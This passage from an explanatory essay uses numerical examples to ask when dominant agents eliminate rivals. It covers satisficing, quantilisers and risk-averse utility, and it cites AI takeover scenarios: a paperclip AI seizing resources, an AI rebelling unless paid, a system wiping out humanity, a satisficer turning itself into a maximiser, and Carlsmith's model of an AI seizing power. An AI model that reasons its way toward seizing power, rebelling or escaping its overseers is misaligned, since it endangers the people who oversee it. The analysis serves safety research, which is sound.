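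Suppose the earlier scores apply in each of two periods. In the first period, the state gives security a weight of 0.6, which makes elimination worth 6.8 and trade 6.2. In the second, the weight is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and the state will learn which before it chooses. If the weight is 0.8, elimination is worth 7.9 and trade 5.6. If it is 0.2, elimination is worth 4.6 and trade 7.4.

| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total at δ = 0.9 |
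|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate now | 6.8 | 6.25 | 12.43 |
| Trade in both periods | 6.2 | 6.5 | 12.05 |
| Trade now, then choose | 6.2 | 7.65 | 13.09 |

A state that compares only the first two plans attacks, but trading first and deciding later is better than either. Waiting gives the state 0.6 less in the first period and 1.4 more on average in the second, so it is worthwhile if δ is above about 0.43. In this example, a patient state leaves the rival alone at first but eliminates it later half the time.

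Waiting is less attractive if the rival may become too strong to remove. Let r be the chance that this happens before the second period. If the only result is that the state must keep trading on the same terms, waiting is still better when r is below about 64%. If the stronger rival is also more dangerous, and the state's security score from trade falls from 5 to 1, waiting is better only when r is below about 23%. Being overtaken can be as permanent as eliminating a rival, so waiting does not keep every option open.

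Waiting also helps only if the state learns something from it. A state that would know no more in the second period than in the first should attack now, because waiting would in effect mean trading in both periods, which is worth less. Free information never makes a maximising agent expect to do worse, since the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney credits this result to Good (1966). But information is not free if a rival grows stronger while the agent waits for it.

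An agent might try to avoid the problem by making sure its aims never change, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even an agent with fixed aims may be unsure of the facts, such as whether a rival's scientists are close to a vaccine or a weapon.

Containment can be the best first step in such cases, even though it loses to elimination or trade under any weights when the state chooses only once. The state gives up a little wealth and knowledge now to keep both options open until it knows which one it wants. If containing the rival in the first period guarantees that the state can still choose freely in the second, this plan is worth 6 + 0.9 × 7.65, or about 12.89, which is more than attacking now. Containment also beats trading first once r is above about 7%,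 if trade would let the rival become both too strong to remove and more dangerous.

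## Whether a satisficing agent leaves rivals alone

So far, the dominant agent has usually chosen the best of its options. A satisficing agent could leave its rivals alone if coexistence is good enough, even when elimination would serve it slightly better.

### Stopping the search early

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to explain how people and organisations choose when they cannot examine every option. Someone selling a house, for example, does not know what offers will arrive. To maximise, the seller would have to estimate the chance of every possible offer and weigh it against the cost of waiting. A satisficing seller instead sets an acceptable price, which Simon called an aspiration level, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises this level if good offers come easily and lowers it if none comes.

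An agent with several aims, such as wealth and safety, can set an aspiration level for each and look for an option that meets them all. It then never has to decide how much wealth a given amount of safety is worth.

Many economists reply that satisficing is only maximising that takes into account the resources used in searching. If a ruler has a treaty worth 90, and another year of planning would use resources worth 5 to improve on the treaty by 3 on average, a maximiser would stop planning too. But an agent seldom knows what a search would find, and working out the best moment to stop can be harder than the original problem.

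On Simon's account, an agent's choice can depend on where its search starts. A ruler who inherits a tolerable peace may never consider conquest, while one whose advisers are all generals may hear an acceptable war plan first and adopt it.

### Turning down something better

In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote defended a bolder claim, that a person can rationally turn down something better even when taking it requires no sacrifice. After a good lunch, someone might refuse a free snack that they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are. Philip Pettit objected that being good enough is no reason to choose the worse of two options, since the better one is good enough too. If a ruler thinks conquest would be better than a treaty, all things considered, the fact that the treaty is good enough gives the ruler no reason to prefer it.

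David Schmidtz defended satisficing as a way of managing a whole life. People who stop looking for a slightly better job have more time for everything else they care about. Michael Byron argued that satisficing is rational only when it serves some larger aim in this way, so it does not replace maximising as an account of rational choice.

If Pettit and Byron are right, a rational satisficer spares its rivals only as long as it has better uses for its time and strength. On Slote's view, it might spare them simply because it is content. This dispute is about what is rational, but an agent can follow a threshold rule even if doing so is irrational. A ruler might follow one out of habit, and an engineer could build a machine that follows one.

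### Four kinds of modesty

People use "satisficing" loosely for several different limits on an agent. Suppose a dominant state wants to keep one harbour open for the coming year. Its chance of success is 0.97 if it coexists with a neighbouring rival and 0.995 if it eliminates that rival, after accounting for the risks of the war.

| What is limited | How the state chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
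| Its goal | It wants only an open harbour, and maximises the chance of having one | Eliminates |
| Its utility | It gains nothing from any success beyond an open harbour, and maximises expected utility | Eliminates |
| Its standard for plans | It accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success | May do either |
| Its search | It examines a few plans and takes the best of them | Eliminates if that is one of the plans it examines |

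A state with a modest goal will still fight for the last 2.5 percentage points. Putting a ceiling on its utility makes no difference here, because although the state then has no reason to fight for a larger prize, it still has reason to protect the one it has.

Only the threshold on plans allows the state to pass up the better chance knowingly. Whether it eliminates the rival then depends on the order of its search if it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, or on the plans' costs if it takes the cheapest acceptable one. A satisficer with a demanding threshold can be as dangerous as a maximiser. At 0.98, for example, elimination is the only acceptable plan. At 0.999 neither plan is acceptable, so the state has to keep searching or lower its standard.

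A limit on search protects the rival only by luck. If elimination is one of ten possible plans and the state examines three at random, it finds that plan 30% of the time.

The first two cases change if conflict brings losses. If an open harbour is worth 1,000 to the state, elimination adds only 25, so even a war with fairly small losses isn't worthwhile. But this holds only if the state cares about something besides the harbour, such as money or lives. If it cared only about the harbour, those losses would matter to it only where they put the harbour at greater risk.

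A longer horizon makes coexistence harder to accept. If the 0.97 chance applies separately to each year, the chance that the harbour stays open falls to 0.94 over two years and 0.74 over ten. Elimination would still give a 0.995 chance if all its risk came from the war. A state that requires a 0.95 chance over the whole ten years must reject coexistence, while one that judges each year's plan separately could accept it every year.

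### When the agent is never quite sure

The reading guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises an extreme case of a modest goal from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. It could keep building equipment to check, and anyone who needed the same resources would be an obstacle.

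The argument that a satisficing AI would keep seizing resources to make sure it had met its goal works best if expansion carries almost no risk. If the AI has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about its ten paperclips, and seizing more resources has a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking people to destroy them, it should not expand. A deadline can also reduce the incentive to expand, because checking after noon cannot change whether there were ten paperclips at noon. A second goal that endless checking would harm can have the same effect.

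The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* distinguishes an agent whose utility has a ceiling from one with a threshold. If the threshold is an expected nine paperclips, an agent that is 90% sure it has made ten can stop, whereas the agent with a ceiling keeps counting.

But a satisficer that can change itself could also reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser or building one. The state in the example could put a general in charge of the harbour, with orders to make it as safe as possible. The general would eliminate the rival, and the plan would easily pass the 0.95 test. Coexistence would also pass, so the test gives the state no reason to prefer the general. The word "want" in the post's title is therefore too strong for this kind of satisficer, though its rule allows it to become a maximiser or build one.

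### A ceiling on what victory is worth

A ceiling on utility does more good when elimination is a real gamble. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly its utility levels off. However rich it becomes, its utility never rises above 1.

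Suppose a system with α = 0.01 has a 50% chance of seizing the whole universe and gets nothing if it fails. Its expected utility from rebelling is at most 0.5. If it thinks people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it, an offer of $394 is enough to win its cooperation. A system that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that people rarely try to take over the world largely because they have a similar attitude to resources.

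The payments need not make the system much more powerful. *Risk-Averse AIs* compares them to the expensive wine a dictator gives to his generals, which does little to help them stage a coup but may make them less inclined to try.

By the same formula, cooperation can never be worth more to the system than the probability that the payment arrives, so a deal is possible only if that probability is higher than q, the system's chance of winning. In the harbour example, the payment's probability of arriving is 0.97 and q is 0.995, so no payment could secure cooperation. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that a system almost certain of victory would rebel. It recommends making deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could then help people prepare for stronger ones.

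Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. At α = 0.1, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

An agent that mainly fears disaster may also attack to prevent one. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a hypothetical system that cares only about human welfare and tries to wipe out humanity to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future. Payments would often restrain such a system, because it could use them to soften a disaster. The paper still advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an otherwise unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. Similarly, a ruler who dreads total ruin above everything may have a strong reason to destroy even a weak neighbour.

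### Counting the acceptable outcomes

Turner and colleagues' theorems about power, described in the last section, concerned agents that maximise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended them to many agents that do not maximise, including satisficers that choose at random among all acceptable outcomes.

One of their examples comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes (death, cherry and apple) are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximiser chooses death in two of the six. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 5 finds death acceptable in four of the six, and in those four it chooses death half the time. Averaged over the six orders, both agents die a third of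 the time, so lowering the standard doesn't change how often the agent dies.

Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing some setting, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads it to the first set can be matched with n settings that lead it to the second, none of them shared, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set. An agent that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so this theorem does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better AI training methods will be easier to redirect, and so more likely to produce systems that seek power.

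If eliminating a rival opened up three outcomes for every one available under coexistence, then by the same reasoning a random satisficer would be three times as likely to end up in a world without the rival as in one with it. But elimination may not open up more outcomes, since interacting with a rival also creates choices.

The satisficer in the theorem also picks an outcome at random and then does whatever is needed to reach it. If Pac-Man picked his *moves* at random, a ghost would soon catch him. Simon's satisficer, by contrast, can begin with familiar plans and stop at the first that is good enough, so it may never consider the many outcomes that would require a war.

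Thorstad objects more generally that the theorems describe what would happen if someone shuffled an agent's values among the possible outcomes, whereas an agent acts on the values it has. The count might worry an engineer who has little control over the values a machine will acquire, but it is much less useful for predicting what a ruler with well-known aims will do.

### Preferring ordinary plans

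Another approach is to build in a preference for ordinary behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design by its researcher Jessica Taylor called a quantiliser. A quantiliser starts with a range of actions weighted by how likely they are, for example by how often people would take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 10%.

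Suppose 0.1% of ordinary rulers in the harbour example would eliminate the rival, 60% would coexist with it, and the rest would do something less effective.

| Share of ordinary behaviour it picks from | Chance that it eliminates the rival |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.1% |
| Top 10% | 1% |
| Top 1% | 10% |
| Top 0.1% | 100% |

A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth of actions is at most ten times as likely as ordinary rulers to choose any given action. Taylor showed that its expected harm is therefore at most ten times theirs, even if its utility function ignores that harm. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. A quantiliser may also avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser, if ordinary people would rarely do so.

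How well a quantiliser protects rivals depends on the behaviour it starts from. If a tenth of ordinary rulers would eliminate the rival, and elimination ranks highest, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth will always eliminate it. Engineers who took their examples from the founders of empires would build an agent that conquers its rivals.

Small risks also add up. A quantiliser with a 1% chance of eliminating its rival each year has about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, which it published, the research group Forethought also described how to train a quantiliser as an open problem.

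### The best peaceful alternative

These designs all change how an agent chooses, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pays equal attention to the options it chooses between. In his analysis, an AI compares its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. It considers how much it would value the power, how much it would dislike the steps needed to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be without trying.

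Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a new name. Suppose this life is worth 100 to her, minus 30 for the lying and stealing, and getting caught is worth −20. The expected value of the theft is then 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 20 = 25, so she steals if her present job is worth 20 but not if it is worth 40. The company could prevent the theft by treating her better, even if she wanted the money as much as ever.

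A rival can use the same approach with a dominant agent by offering it a better settlement. Carlsmith also points out that seizing power takes time. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no use for more computers, since it could not get them before the deadline.

The calculation is much simpler for an agent that can take over easily and in many different ways. It hardly has to worry about failure, and can probably find a method that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. It will then seize power if the result is even slightly better than its best peaceful alternative. The harbour state is nearly in this position if it loses nothing by going to war. A maximiser still gives up an excellent peaceful alternative for a 2.5-point gain, while a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can accept that alternative.

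### One aim or many, maximising or satisficing

The claim is that a far-sighted agent with many aims should eliminate its rivals, while one satisfied with a single modest goal need not. These agents differ both in how many aims they have and in whether they settle for a good enough result. We can separate the effects of these differences with the state from the last section, which scored its options for security, wealth and knowledge. Elimination scored 9, 4 and 3, containment scored 6 on all three, and trade scored 5, 8 and 8. In the table, the satisficing state accepts any option that scores at least 5 on every aim it has.

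| | Security only | Security, wealth and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Eliminates | Trades, if all three count equally |
| Satisficing | May eliminate, contain or trade | Contains or trades |

The maximiser with one aim is the most dangerous agent in this example. The rival is safer when the agent has more aims or accepts less than the best outcome, and the satisficer with three aims never eliminates it.

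Extra aims protect the rival differently in the two rows. For a maximiser, they have to outweigh security. In the last section, replacing knowledge with control of a disputed river was enough to make elimination beat trade again. A satisficer would still reject elimination in that case, because it rejects any option that fails even one of its standards. Elimination scores only 4 for wealth, and success on other aims can't make up for that.

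The veto can also work against the rival. If the state requires at least 7 for security, neither trade nor containment is good enough. If security is its only aim, it must eliminate the rival. If it has all three aims and requires at least 5 on each of the other two, no option is acceptable, and the rival's safety depends on which standard the state lowers first.

When outcomes are uncertain, having more aims can make a satisficer more aggressive. Suppose the harbour state has ten independent aims, each with a 97% chance of success under coexistence and a 99.5% chance under elimination. Its chance of achieving all ten is 74% under coexistence and 95.1% under elimination. A state that requires a 95% chance of achieving everything could accept either plan with one aim, but only elimination with ten. If a single event, such as a blockade, would ruin all ten aims together, the chance under coexistence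 stays at 97% and the extra aims make no difference.

### Satisficers among maximisers

A satisficer that starts out dominant may not stay dominant. If it is content to grow by 2% a year while a maximising rival grows by 4%, the rival doubles in relative size in about 36 years. The satisficer's chance of keeping its harbour under coexistence might then fall from 0.97 to below the 0.95 it requires. By that time, eliminating the rival may also be too risky to meet that requirement, whereas a maximiser would have attacked earlier, when its chances were better. A rising rival that wants to be left alone therefore has good reason to keep the satisficer feeling secure.

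Economists have long debated whether competition eliminates firms that do not maximise profits. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that surviving firms will tend to behave as if they maximised profits, even if nobody in them does the calculation. In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner presented a model with the opposite result. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to its owners keeps too little money in reserve and is certain to fail eventually, but some firms that pay out less can survive indefinitely.

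Maximising expected value can be just as risky in a conflict. In the worked example at the start, a patient maximiser accepted a one-in-five chance of disaster to eliminate its rival. If 100 such agents each took that gamble against five rivals in turn, only about 33 would win every time. A satisficer that stayed out of these wars would outlast most of the maximisers. But it might have to live beside one of the winners, which would have five fewer rivals to hold it back.
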